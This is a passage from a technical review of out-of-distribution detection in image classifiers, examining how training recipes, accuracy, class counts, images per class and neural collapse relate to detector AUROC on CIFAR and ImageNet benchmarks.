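Krumpl and colleagues covered a much wider range of training methods. All 56 of their classifiers are ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet-1K, and none was optimised for OOD detection. One is the standard network, which has an accuracy of 76.19%. Of the others, 22 use different ways of distorting or mixing the training images, 15 belong to a series on adversarial training, ten follow modern recipes for high accuracy, and seven first learn features by comparing images with one another. The last keeps its spatial filters at random values. The team ran 21 detectors on each network with eight OOD sets: the five from the ImageNet benchmark, two sets of simple greyscale images (MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing) and a group of synthetic images.

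Detection first improves with accuracy and then gets worse, but both trends are weak. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.38 up to the accuracy of the standard network, −0.082 from there on, and 0.04 over all the models. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 14% in the lower range, less than 1% in the upper range and close to zero overall.

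The correlations are small partly because of how they were computed. With only 27 models in the upper range, a coefficient of −0.082 could not be statistically significant, yet the reported p-value is far below 0.001. The calculation must therefore use thousands of separate results, one for each combination of model, detector and type of OOD image. Differences between detectors and between OOD sets then act as noise. The paper also lists each model's accuracy and its average AUROC, and ranking the models by those averages gives much stronger correlations:

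| Models | Number | Correlation over separate results | Correlation over model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than the standard network | 29 | 0.38 | about 0.7 |
| Standard network and more accurate ones | 27 | −0.082 | about −0.6 |
| All | 56 | 0.04 | about 0 |

Averaged over detectors, the rise and the fall are both substantial, and they cancel almost exactly. Accuracy predicts detection quality much less well for a single detector on a single OOD set.

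Adversarial training produced 15 of the 29 models that are less accurate than the standard network, including the two least accurate. It trains a network on images altered by small perturbations designed to fool it, and larger perturbations usually lower accuracy on ordinary images more. Within the adversarial series, average AUROC closely follows accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. Accuracy is 75.90% and AUROC is 88.90% at the mildest setting, where the perturbation is zero, and they fall to 54.55% and 70.62% at the harshest.

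This is close to a controlled experiment, because mainly the size and type of the perturbation change. But besides reducing accuracy, the perturbation narrows the differences between the logits, which are what confidence scores measure. Other ways of losing accuracy harm detection less. A network trained only on pictures repainted in artistic styles has an accuracy of 60.22% and an AUROC of 84.65%, while an adversarially trained one with slightly higher accuracy, 62.86%, reaches an AUROC of only 79.85%.

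Models of equal accuracy can differ widely at the top of the range as well. These six networks are within 0.3 points of one another in accuracy:

| Training | ID accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon (pulls features of the same class together) | 77.37 | 79.02 |
| PixMix (mixes in abstract patterns), 90 epochs | 77.43 | 88.07 |
| timm A3 (a modern recipe) | 77.45 | 79.07 |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen distortions) | 77.52 | 89.54 |
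| MixUp (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| AugMix (blends distorted copies of one image) | 77.63 | 89.72 |

SupCon and AugMix differ by almost 11 points, about as much as MSP differs between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even though they use the same architecture and training images and reach nearly the same accuracy. MixUp's poor result agrees with the CIFAR-10 experiment by Wang and colleagues, where MixUp gave the highest accuracy and the worst detection.

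Of the 26 models that are more accurate than the standard network, only AugMix and AutoAugment have a higher average AUROC, each by less than a point. The most accurate model, at 80.92%, uses the TorchVision 2 recipe, which combines MixUp with several other techniques. Its average AUROC is 74.33%, almost 15 points below the standard network's.

The TorchVision 2 recipe includes label smoothing, but detection improved clearly when Vaze and colleagues added label smoothing on Tiny ImageNet. The recipe combines too many techniques to tell which of them harms detection.

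Krumpl and colleagues also found that calibration, or how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, is only a slightly better guide to detection. The correlation between calibration error and AUROC is −0.17, and it comes almost entirely from the adversarially trained models.

### Where the variation comes from

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to estimate how much each of three factors contributed to the variation in AUROC: the model, the detector and the type of OOD image (near, far, extreme or synthetic).

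It also measures interactions between detectors and models. Suppose one detector scores 90% with model A and 70% with model B, while another scores 70% with A and 90% with B. Both detectors average 80%, as do both models, so all the variation comes from the pairing of detector and model.

| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Type of OOD image | 34.22 |
| Model and detector together | 21.05 |
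| Model alone | 9.69 |
| All three together | 8.66 |
| Detector alone | 7.08 |
| Detector and type of OOD image together | 5.30 |
| Model and type of OOD image together | 3.39 |
| Unexplained | 10.62 |

If accuracy affected all detectors equally on all OOD images, it could explain at most the 9.69% of the variance attributed to the model alone, because accuracy is a property of the model. Even a measure that predicted every model's average AUROC perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.31 (the square root of 0.0969) with the individual results. Accuracy could also affect some detectors more than others, and that effect would count towards the interaction between model and detector.

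The shares depend on what the researchers included. When they left out the near-OOD images, on which all detectors struggle, the share for the type of OOD image fell to about 7% and the share for the interaction between model and detector rose to about a third. When they left out any other type instead, the interaction's share stayed above 16%. The interaction is large in every version, but its exact size is not very informative.

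The training recipe often affects detection most on the extreme and synthetic images, which should be the easiest to detect. MSP's gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was also widest on MNIST digits. Perhaps scores for such images depend on incidental details of training because nothing in the training set resembles them.

### Specialists and generalists among detectors

In the lower accuracy range, MSP's AUROC rises steeply with accuracy, while KNN's rises only modestly. In the upper range, SCALE and ReAct lose the most and GRAM hardly changes. ReAct's FPR95 on the plant photographs of iNaturalist is 17% with the standard network, 40% with MixUp, 59% with CutMix (which pastes a piece of one image into another) and 89% with TorchVision 2.

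ReAct and SCALE work well with the standard training recipe because they exploit the unusually large activations that OOD images tend to produce in the resulting model's features. Newer recipes change that pattern, so clipping or rescaling the activations no longer separates OOD images from in-distribution ones. Krumpl and colleagues retuned each detector's hyperparameters for every model, so outdated settings don't explain the result.

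GRAM and fDBD depend less on how large the activations are. fDBD is based on the distance between an image's features and the classifier's decision boundaries. On average over the 56 models, GRAM's AUROC is 1.7 points lower than on the standard network, and fDBD's is 2.2 points lower.

SCALE has the best average rank of the 21 detectors, even though it is excellent with some training recipes and mediocre with others. Its average rank is 5.15, compared with 6.54 for GRAM, but the margins of error overlap. Krumpl and colleagues consider the top detectors on the usual benchmarks reliable for networks with standard training, but they recommend detectors such as KNN and GRAM when the training is heavily modified.

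This affects the comparison between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In the benchmark, ReAct scores 7 points higher on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-100, using the standard ResNet-50. With the TorchVision 2 version, which is almost 5 points more accurate, ReAct makes so many errors that this lead would very likely vanish. ImageNet's advantage with activation-shaping detectors therefore depends as much on how the network was trained as on the dataset.

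An appendix to the study repeats the tests on four ViT-B/16 transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K. They classify more accurately than the ResNets but don't detect OOD images better. KNN and GRAM perform comparatively well on them, while activation-shaping detectors perform much worse than on the ResNets, which matches the results of Kim and colleagues on other transformers. Four models are too few to show a trend, and they differ from the ResNets in architecture as well as training. GRAM also failed on the small transformers in the study by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, so it remains doubtful that it performs consistently across architectures.

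### Why damage and improvement have different effects

The experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different ranges of accuracy. Wrong labels and strong adversarial training reduce a classifier's accuracy well below what its architecture can reach, and detection usually gets worse. Very long training and modern training recipes add the last few points of accuracy, and detection may then improve slightly, stay the same or get much worse.

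The number of mistakes explains only a small part of either effect. Krumpl and colleagues found an average gap of about 10 points between correctly classified and misclassified ID images, so classifying one more image in every hundred correctly should add only about 0.1 points. TorchVision 2 should then gain about half a point over the standard network, but it loses almost 15. The network with the harshest adversarial training should lose about 2 points, but it loses 18. Even with MSP's wider gap of 23 points, the first network should gain about 1 point and the second should lose about 5. Most of the change in both cases must come from something else that the training does to the network's features and confidence.

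A toy example from Tajwar and colleagues shows why high accuracy doesn't guarantee good OOD detection. They placed two classes of points on a plane, one around (−10, −10) and the other around (−2, −2), and trained a classifier that separates them with a straight line and 100% accuracy. The OOD points lie around (6.5, 6.5), beyond the second class and about three times as far from the line as either class. Since confidence grows with distance from the line, every OOD point gets a higher MSP than every ID point, and the AUROC is 0%. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. More training would raise the classifier's confidence on both sides of the line, but the OOD points would still get higher MSPs than the ID points.

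In a second toy set, the OOD points lie between the two classes, close to the dividing line and to a few stray ID points. Accuracy is again 100%, but now MSP scores 100% and the distance-based detector only 32.5%. In both cases, detection depends on where the OOD points fall, which accuracy on ID points doesn't measure.

Damaging the training has a more predictable effect on detection because it directly affects the scores of ID images. A network trained on random labels or under strong perturbations makes less confident predictions on ID images, so their scores drop towards those of OOD images, whichever OOD images are used.

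The benchmark's CIFAR-100 classifier has neither kind of damage, since it was trained on correct labels with the same architecture and standard training as the CIFAR-10 classifier. If it behaves like a damaged network, the cause must be its task, which has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images per class.

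## Experiments that change the classes or the number of images

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and so a tenth as many images per class. Either difference could make detection worse. Extra classes may make the classifier less sure of familiar images, and a class with few examples may be hard to learn. Comparing the two datasets can't separate these explanations, because both numbers change at once.

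### Images per class

Kim and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suspect that 500 images per class are too few for the CIFAR-100 classifier to learn discriminative features. They suggest this partly to explain their own method's weak results on CIFAR-100, and they ran no experiment that varied the number of images.

The benchmark allows a rough check of whether AUROC rises with the number of training images per class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, ImageNet-1K has about 1,200 and CIFAR-100 has 500. Average AUROC falls in the same order for MSP, energy, KNN, Mahalanobis and ReAct, but SCALE does best on ImageNet-1K and ASH does worst on CIFAR-10. The five matches are weak evidence because three datasets fall into any given order by chance one time in six, and the detectors all run on the same classifiers, so they aren't independent tests.

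Neither the number of classes nor the number of images per class can explain the results by itself. MSP scores 6 points higher on ImageNet-200 than on ImageNet-1K, although both have the same number of images per class. It also scores 9 points higher on ImageNet-200 than on CIFAR-100, although ImageNet-200 has twice as many classes.

### How similar classes dilute confidence

Adding classes is likely to hurt MSP because the softmax probabilities must add up to one, so a class that resembles the correct one takes probability away from it.

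Suppose one classifier has the classes big cat, car and ship, and a second one splits big cat into lion, tiger and leopard. For a photograph of a lion, the first outputs logits of 6, 1 and 1. The second outputs 6 for lion, 5 each for tiger and leopard, and 1 each for car and ship. For a photograph of a washing machine, which belongs to none of their classes, both classifiers output 4 for car and 1 for every other class.

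| Image and classifier | MSP | Highest logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion, three classes | 0.99 | 6 | 6.01 |
| Washing machine, three classes | 0.91 | 4 | 4.09 |
| Lion, five classes | 0.57 | 6 | 6.56 |
| Washing machine, five classes | 0.83 | 4 | 4.18 |

With three classes, all three scores rank the lion above the washing machine. With five, MSP ranks the washing machine above the lion, although the second classifier still labels the lion correctly. The highest logit doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the other classes. The energy score rises a little for the lion, because the high logits for tiger and leopard add to the sum.

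Similar classes do more damage here than a large number of dissimilar ones. If $n$ other classes all trail the winner by a gap of $g$ in their logits, then

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-g}}.$$

When the largest logit exceeds each of the others by 5, MSP is 0.94 with 9 other classes but only 0.13 with 999. Training can easily make up for this by widening the gap, since a gap of about 9.7 brings MSP back to 0.94 even with 999 other classes. A network lowers its loss by widening the gap between the logits for lion and ship. It can't safely do the same for lion and tiger if it sometimes confuses them, because a confident mistake greatly increases the loss.

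Detectors that use logits avoid only part of the problem, although Humblot-Renaux and colleagues describe them as bypassing the squashing effect of softmax. The example assumes that splitting the big cats leaves the lion's top logit at 6, but training doesn't guarantee this because the loss depends only on differences between logits. A network may well give lower logits to images that are hard to classify.

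If dilution caused much of the gap between the datasets, the highest logit should do far better than MSP on CIFAR-100. In tests by Kim and colleagues, it leads MSP by 0.04 points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50. The lead doesn't always grow with the number of classes, though. Zhang and colleagues found a lead of only about 0.4 points on ImageNet-200, which has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100. The lead follows the classifiers' error rates more closely than their class counts, which makes sense if confusion between classes is what dilutes confidence.

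Using the highest logit instead of MSP reduces the drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 only slightly, from 11.6 points to 10.1. The highest logit's advantage over MSP also depends on the network. On seven of the ten ImageNet networks that Kim and colleagues tested, the highest logit does worse than MSP, although all ten have the same 1,000 classes.

### The same images with 20 or 100 labels

CIFAR-100 labels each image with one of 100 classes and with one of 20 groups of five classes, such as trees, fish and people. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained classifiers on each set of labels as part of their study of label noise. Only the labels differ between the two cases, while the training images, test images and OOD sets stay the same, so this is the closest thing to a controlled test of the two explanations.

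Grouping reduces the number of classes from 100 to 20 and raises the number of images per class from 500 to 2,500, so both explanations predict better detection. The table shows the best result for each detector with correct labels.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, 20 groups | CIFAR-100, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per class | 5,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| AUROC (%): MSP | 91.34 | 80.51 | 79.85 |
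| AUROC (%): highest logit | 91.26 | 82.66 | 81.45 |
| AUROC (%): energy | 91.31 | 82.74 | 81.41 |
| AUROC (%): KNN | 93.63 | 84.16 | 83.29 |
| AUROC (%): Mahalanobis | 96.07 | 80.07 | 80.10 |
| AUROC (%): GRAM | 94.45 | 82.07 | 82.93 |
| AUROC (%): average of all 20 detectors | 91.1 | 80.8 | 80.7 |

Grouping the classes makes almost no difference to detection quality. Twelve of the 20 detectors do better with grouped classes, and the other eight do worse. The 20 detectors gain about 0.1 points on average, while the gap to CIFAR-10 is more than 10 points.

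The groups are much closer to CIFAR-10 in both the number of classes and the number of images per class. If detection improved by the same amount with each doubling of the images per class, going from 500 to 2,500 would close 70% of the detection gap between 500 and 5,000, a gain of 8 points for MSP. If it improved by the same amount with each added image, the gain would be 5 points. The actual gain is 0.7 points. The same calculations for the number of classes predict gains of 8 and 10 points.

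The result is also evidence against the idea that similar classes dilute MSP. If they did, splitting each group into five similar classes should widen the lead of the highest logit over MSP, but the lead falls from 2.2 points with the groups to 1.6 with the original classes.

These figures are medians over the seven OOD sets. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues give the means in their supplement, and these favour the groups slightly more, by about 0.5 points on average. MSP gains 1.2 points from grouping and Mahalanobis gains 6. The version of Mahalanobis that uses several layers loses 6 points, so the gain may not come from having more images for each class average. Differences of this size between individual detectors probably reflect particular OOD sets more than the labels.

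The supplement also helps to rule out overlap between the classes and the OOD images as the main reason that extra classes hurt detection. The more classes a dataset has, the more likely a supposedly OOD image is to contain one of them. CIFAR-100 has classes for men, women and children, for example, and the scenes in Places365 often include people. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues left Places365 out for this reason and chose the other sets to avoid overlap as far as possible. MSP still scores 11.5 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so overlap can't be the main cause.

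The supplement shows accuracy only as points in scatter plots, without a figure for each set of labels, but the groups must be easier to predict than the classes. A classifier that mistakes a maple for an oak still gets the group right. A 100-class classifier can be turned into a 20-group one by looking up the group of each predicted class, and this can't lower its accuracy. If a third of the benchmark classifier's mistakes stay within a group, its accuracy would rise from 77.25% to about 85%. At the rate that Vaze and colleagues found on Tiny ImageNet, that should add about 5 points of AUROC. A network trained directly on the groups might be somewhat less accurate than this, but it probably wouldn't lose the whole advantage. So the comparison probably counts against the accuracy explanation as well.

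This comparison warrants caution because each figure is the best of 18 classifiers, chosen by test score, and the best one for the groups may have a different architecture from the best one for the classes. Training on more classes may also produce better features, which could offset the disadvantages of having more classes. For example, one group contains lawn mowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors, and a network that must tell these apart may learn more detailed features than one that can treat them all as "other vehicles".

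The most important limit is that grouping changes the labels but not the images. A network trained on the groups still has only 500 images of maples and 500 of rockets. If the difficulty comes from having too few images of each kind of object, new labels won't help. The experiment is therefore evidence against Kim and colleagues' suspicion if "class" means a label, but not if it means a kind of object.

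### More classes with new images

Going from ImageNet-200 to ImageNet-1K also multiplies the number of classes by five, but the number of images per class stays about the same. The OOD sets don't change. The table shows results from Zhang and colleagues.

| AUROC (%) | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.34 | 76.02 | 90.13 | 85.23 |
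| Energy | 82.50 | 75.89 | 90.86 | 89.47 |
| KNN | 81.57 | 71.10 | 93.16 | 90.18 |
| ReAct | 81.87 | 77.38 | 92.31 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 82.38 | 78.17 | 93.90 | 95.74 |

On near-OOD images, all five detectors lose 4 to 10 points with 1,000 classes. On far-OOD images, MSP loses 5 points, KNN loses 3, and energy loses about 1, while ReAct and ASH improve slightly. A larger number of classes seems to matter mainly when the OOD images resemble the ID ones. This is plausible because a classifier with 1,000 classes has more classes to confuse an unfamiliar object with.

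Part of the near-OOD drop comes from how Vaze and colleagues built SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets. They chose categories similar to the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A classifier trained on only 200 of those classes lacks the closest matches for many SSB-hard categories, so the images are less similar to its training classes. The 1,000-class classifier is also a deeper network. If the extra depth helps detection, the table understates the harm from adding classes.

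The pattern is reversed from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, where MSP loses more on far-OOD images (13 points) than on near-OOD ones (8 points). Extra classes like those in ImageNet wouldn't produce this pattern.

With five times as many classes, MSP's average over all OOD sets falls by about 6 points on ImageNet but only 1.2 on CIFAR-100. The extra ImageNet classes add new kinds of images, while the extra CIFAR-100 labels don't, so the variety of the ID images may matter more than the number of labels. However, the ImageNet classifiers also differ by 10 points in accuracy, so this comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of accuracy.

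Huang and Li introduced MOS, a training method, in 2021 to make detection less sensitive to the number of classes. MOS divides the classes into groups, adds an "others" option to each group and computes a separate softmax within it. An image counts as ID if "others" has a low probability in at least one group. In the earlier example, a group with lion, tiger, leopard and an "others" logit of 1 would give "others" a probability of 0.4%, so the lion would count as ID even though the classifier is unsure which cat it is.

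This should remove the dilution, but MOS does poorly in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. On ImageNet-1K it scores 72.85% on near-OOD images and 82.75% on far-OOD images, about 3 points below MSP on both. On ImageNet-200 it is at least 10 points below MSP on both. With CIFAR-100, the two methods are almost equal on near-OOD images. MOS also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 76.18% to 72.81%, so a better-trained version might detect more. Still, these results are no evidence that competition between classes limits MSP.

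### Training on a tenth of the images

Tajwar and colleagues varied the number of images by training ResNet-34s on all of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and then on only the first 10% of the images in each class. This reduced CIFAR-10 to 500 images per class, as many as the full CIFAR-100 has.

In the table, "other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 classifiers and CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-100 classifiers. All figures except the image counts are percentages, and the AUROCs are averages over three runs.

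| Training set | Images per class | ID accuracy | MSP, other CIFAR | MSP, SVHN | Mahalanobis, other CIFAR | Mahalanobis, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all | 5,000 | 95.75 | 86.7 | 95.0 | 89.7 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10, one tenth | 500 | 82.21 | 77.8 | 60.5 | 72.7 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-100, all | 500 | 79.26 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100, one tenth | 50 | 37.37 | 61.0 | 55.8 | 55.3 | 82.3 |

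The "other CIFAR" results fit the images-per-class explanation closely. With 500 images per class, MSP scores 77.8% on CIFAR-10 and 78.1% on CIFAR-100, so the gap of almost 9 points disappears. With Mahalanobis, the gap reverses slightly. But the two classifiers also have similar accuracy, so the accuracy explanation fits just as well. The match could also be partly a coincidence, because the OOD images aren't the same.

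With SVHN, every classifier is tested on the same OOD images, and neither explanation fits the MSP results. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 500 images per class scores 20 points lower than the full CIFAR-100 classifier, although it is 3 points more accurate. It scores only 5 points higher than the CIFAR-100 classifier trained on 50 images per class, which misclassifies more than 60% of its ID images. The total number of training images fits these results better. Both classifiers trained on 5,000 images do badly, and both trained on 50,000 do much better.

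The study also uses two other OOD sets with both CIFAR datasets, resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of the LSUN scene collection. MSP again does worse with the reduced CIFAR-10 than with the full CIFAR-100, by 6.5 and 1.5 points. These sets are less informative than SVHN because their images contain obvious artefacts that make them easy to detect, which is why Zhang and colleagues excluded them from their benchmark.

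The length of training may explain some of the collapse on SVHN. Tajwar and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on the full datasets and 1,000 on the reduced ones. Training on the reduced datasets still involved half as many weight updates, but the network trained on each image five times as often and had more opportunity to memorise it. In the same group's experiment with longer training, the AUROC on SVHN also seemed to fall beyond 200 epochs.

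On SVHN, Mahalanobis loses far less than MSP when the classifier is trained on fewer images. With a tenth of CIFAR-10, it drops by 5 points, while MSP drops by more than 34. With 50 images per CIFAR-100 class, Mahalanobis still reaches 82.3%. Evidently, the features of a badly trained classifier can separate house numbers from ordinary objects even when its confidence can't. This doesn't fit well with the suspicion that the features lack the necessary information, at least for images as different as house numbers. On the resized Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images, though, Mahalanobis is almost at chance with the reduced CIFAR-100 (52.0% and 50.9%).

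A small dataset can also harm a detector without making the classifier worse. Mahalanobis estimates a covariance matrix, which has about 131,000 distinct entries for 512 features. Tajwar and colleagues blame this step for the method's poor results with little data. MSP beats Mahalanobis on only 2 of their 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets with the full data, but on 9 with a tenth of it.

POD is a detector designed to avoid the covariance matrix. For each class, it averages the squared distances from an image's features to those of 20 training images, and its score is the average for the closest class. POD's AUROC also falls sharply when the CIFAR-10 training set is cut to a tenth of its size, from 89.3% to 77.9% on CIFAR-100 images and from 94.7% to 76.2% on SVHN. A lack of data therefore affects more than the covariance matrix.

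Training on less data can improve one measure of detection while worsening another. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, MSP's AUROC falls by 9 points on the reduced CIFAR-10. But the share of ID images it wrongly flags while catching 95% of the OOD images improves from 68.9% to 59.3%. That share depends on the OOD images to which the network assigns the highest confidence. A network trained on less data may assign those images lower confidence, even if it separates ID from OOD images less well overall.

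The results with SVHN as the ID dataset show that the number of images needed per class depends on the dataset. A tenth of SVHN has about 730 images per digit, not many more than CIFAR-100 has per class. A classifier trained on that tenth still has an accuracy of 91.95%, and MSP averages 92.6% over six OOD sets, only 3 points less than with all the images. House numbers vary much less than photographs of animals or vehicles, so a network can learn to recognize a "7" from far fewer examples.

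## What is measured inside weaker and stronger classifiers

If the CIFAR-100 classifier gives a detector worse signals, the network should look different inside. "Unstable internal signals" can mean that images of one class land far apart in feature space, that a familiar object activates its usual features only weakly, or that two networks trained in the same way give the same unfamiliar images quite different scores. Researchers have measured all of these, but seldom on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers side by side.

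### How tightly a class clusters

Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, is a pattern that appears when training continues after a network classifies every training image correctly. The features of each class shrink towards the class average, and the averages move apart until they are equally far from one another. Each class's weights line up with its average, so choosing the highest logit becomes the same as choosing the nearest average. The collapse starts early, but ordinary training usually stops before it is complete.

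The usual measure of the shrinking, known as NC1, is

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class averages, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. The dagger marks a kind of inverse that still works when the averages don't fill the whole feature space. Suppose there are two classes and a single feature, with class averages of 0 and 10 and a variance of 1 within each class. The averages are each 5 from the centre, so $\Sigma_B = 25$ and NC1 is 1/25/2 = 0.02. If the variance within each class rises to 9, NC1 rises to 0.18. Doubling every feature value changes nothing, because the clusters and the distances between them grow together.

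If poor learning means loose clusters, NC1 should be higher for the CIFAR-100 classifier than for the CIFAR-10 one. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) recommends NC1 as a check on how well a dataset fits the theory behind its detector, but describes this check only as possible in principle and gives no values for the three datasets. Even with those values, NC1 would be an incomplete test, because it describes training images while AUROC depends on test images, and a network can cluster its training images tightly and still scatter new ones. NC1 also doesn't measure where the network places OOD images.

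### What extra spread does to the scores

Greater spread can lower AUROC even if the average ID and OOD scores stay the same. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{ID}} - \mu_{\text{OOD}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{ID}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{OOD}}^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each set and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the means are one unit apart and both standard deviations are 0.5. The fraction is then 1.41, and AUROC is about 92%. Doubling the ID standard deviation to 1 lowers the fraction to 0.89 and AUROC to about 81%. This drop is as large as MSP's drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, although the average ID image looks no less familiar than before.

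Moving the means closer together could lower AUROC by the same amount. The two causes affect FPR95 differently, and the difference depends on how FPR95 is defined.

| Score distributions | AUROC (%) | OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted (%) | ID images flagged when 95% of OOD images are caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means 1 apart, both deviations 0.5 | 92 | 36 | 36 |
| Means 1 apart, ID deviation 1 | 81 | 90 | 43 |
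| Means 0.63 apart, both deviations 0.5 | 81 | 65 | 65 |

Widely spread ID scores do much more harm when the detector has to accept 95% of ID images, because these include images in the low tail. The benchmark results show this asymmetry. In tests by Kim and colleagues, MSP with the CIFAR-100 classifier accepts 80.53% of OOD images under the first definition. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it flags 57.40% of ID images under the second. On ImageNet-1K, the figures are 68.59% and 57.14%.

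We can estimate the spread of the scores from these pairs. The estimated ID standard deviation is about 1.4 times the OOD one on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 times on ImageNet-1K. The same calculation predicts AUROCs of 79% and 82%, close to the measured values. MSP scores are far from normally distributed, but AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so the calculation requires only that some rescaling would make both sets roughly normal. The estimate is still rough because it combines tests by two groups and averages over several OOD sets.

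There is some evidence that in-distribution (ID) scores are more spread out for a CIFAR-100 classifier than for an ImageNet classifier of the same accuracy. Loose clusters of features could cause this spread, but so could misclassified images and images that fit two classes equally well, since both would produce a long tail of low scores.

### Experiments with tighter and looser clusters

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) measured neural collapse and OOD detection at various layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Across layers and four OOD datasets, stronger collapse was associated with better detection (a Pearson correlation of 0.77). The features of more collapsed layers also transferred less well to learning new classes (a correlation of −0.60).

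All the layers belong to the same network, so differences in accuracy can't explain the correlation. But later layers also represent more abstract properties of an image than earlier ones do, which might help detection even if their clusters were no tighter.

Harun and colleagues then controlled collapse directly. They divided a network into an encoder, which they discouraged from collapsing, and an extra block after it, which they pushed to collapse. For the encoder, they added a penalty

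$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \log \min_{i \neq n} \lVert \bar z_n - \bar z_i \rVert,$$

where $\bar z_n$ is the feature vector of image $n$ divided by its length and $N$ is the number of images in the batch. The penalty is large when an image has a very close neighbour, so training spreads the features out. The extra block has fixed weights whose directions are as far apart as possible, the arrangement that neural collapse would eventually produce. Harun and colleagues report that this network does well at both detection and transfer. This is better evidence than the correlation across layers, though the extra block changes the architecture as well as the clustering.

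According to Harun and colleagues, Haas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 after dividing the penultimate features by their length during training, which strengthened collapse and made ID and OOD images easier to separate. Label smoothing also strengthens collapse. This may explain why it raised AUROC by much more than accuracy in Vaze and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet experiment, since tighter clusters could improve detection without correcting many mistakes.

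These results support the idea that clustering matters, but they don't show that weak clustering causes the gap between the datasets. In earlier work, Harun and colleagues found that collapse in a network's intermediate layers depends heavily on the number of classes, the image resolution and how training images are distorted. CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 in the number of classes, and ImageNet differs from both in all three factors.

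### Clusters and distance from the origin

*Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) uses the theory to explain why detectors rank differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As a network approaches collapse, the features of ID images should move towards the weights of their predicted class. They should also move away from the origin, because this gives the classes room to spread out. The network isn't trained on OOD images, so nothing pushes their features in either direction.

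Their detector measures how closely an image's features align with the weights of its predicted class, after subtracting the average training feature vector $\mu_G$:

$$\text{pScore} = \cos(w_c,\, a - \mu_G)\,\lVert w_c \rVert.$$

The detector's score can also include a multiple of the feature vector's length. The detector was tested on a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set. By epoch 50, before the network was fully trained, it had an AUROC of 94.44%, compared with 91.27% for MSP.

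Liu and Qin describe clustering as less pronounced in the standard ImageNet ResNet-50. That would explain why KNN, which depends on clusters, does well on CIFAR-10 but less well on ImageNet. The energy score, ASH and SCALE all use feature length to some extent, which would explain their strength on ImageNet. Clustering needs to be measured separately, for example with NC1, because the argument would be circular if the only sign of weak clustering were poor results from detectors that rely on it.

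Kim and Yoon ran Liu and Qin's detector with and without the length term. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the term raised AUROC from 83.88% to 85.17%. With or without it, AUROC was 90.38% on CIFAR-10 and 81.38% on CIFAR-100. This fits Park and colleagues' suspicion that feature length is informative on ImageNet and mostly noise on CIFAR-10. A detector on CIFAR-100 may therefore gain little from length, as on CIFAR-10, and also have less distinct clusters to work with.

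Feature length can even make detection worse. Mahalanobis++ (Müller and Hein, 2025) divides features by their length before applying the Mahalanobis detector. MahaVar, Kim and Yoon's detector, adds one more term to Mahalanobis++. The table gives the average AUROC over the benchmark's OOD sets. The first ImageNet figure is from Kim and colleagues.

| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K (ResNet-50) |
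|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 88.12 | 66.85 | 66.58 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.80 | 82.75 | 87.05 |
| MahaVar | 91.12 | 83.80 | 88.24 |

Ignoring feature length raises the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by 16 points on CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet, but by less than 3 on CIFAR-10. The gap between the two CIFAR datasets shrinks from 21 points to 8. The classifiers and their accuracies don't change, so most of the original gap came from how the detector treated the features. The remaining 8 points are close to the gaps for other detectors and are harder to explain this way.

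### Distances to all the other classes

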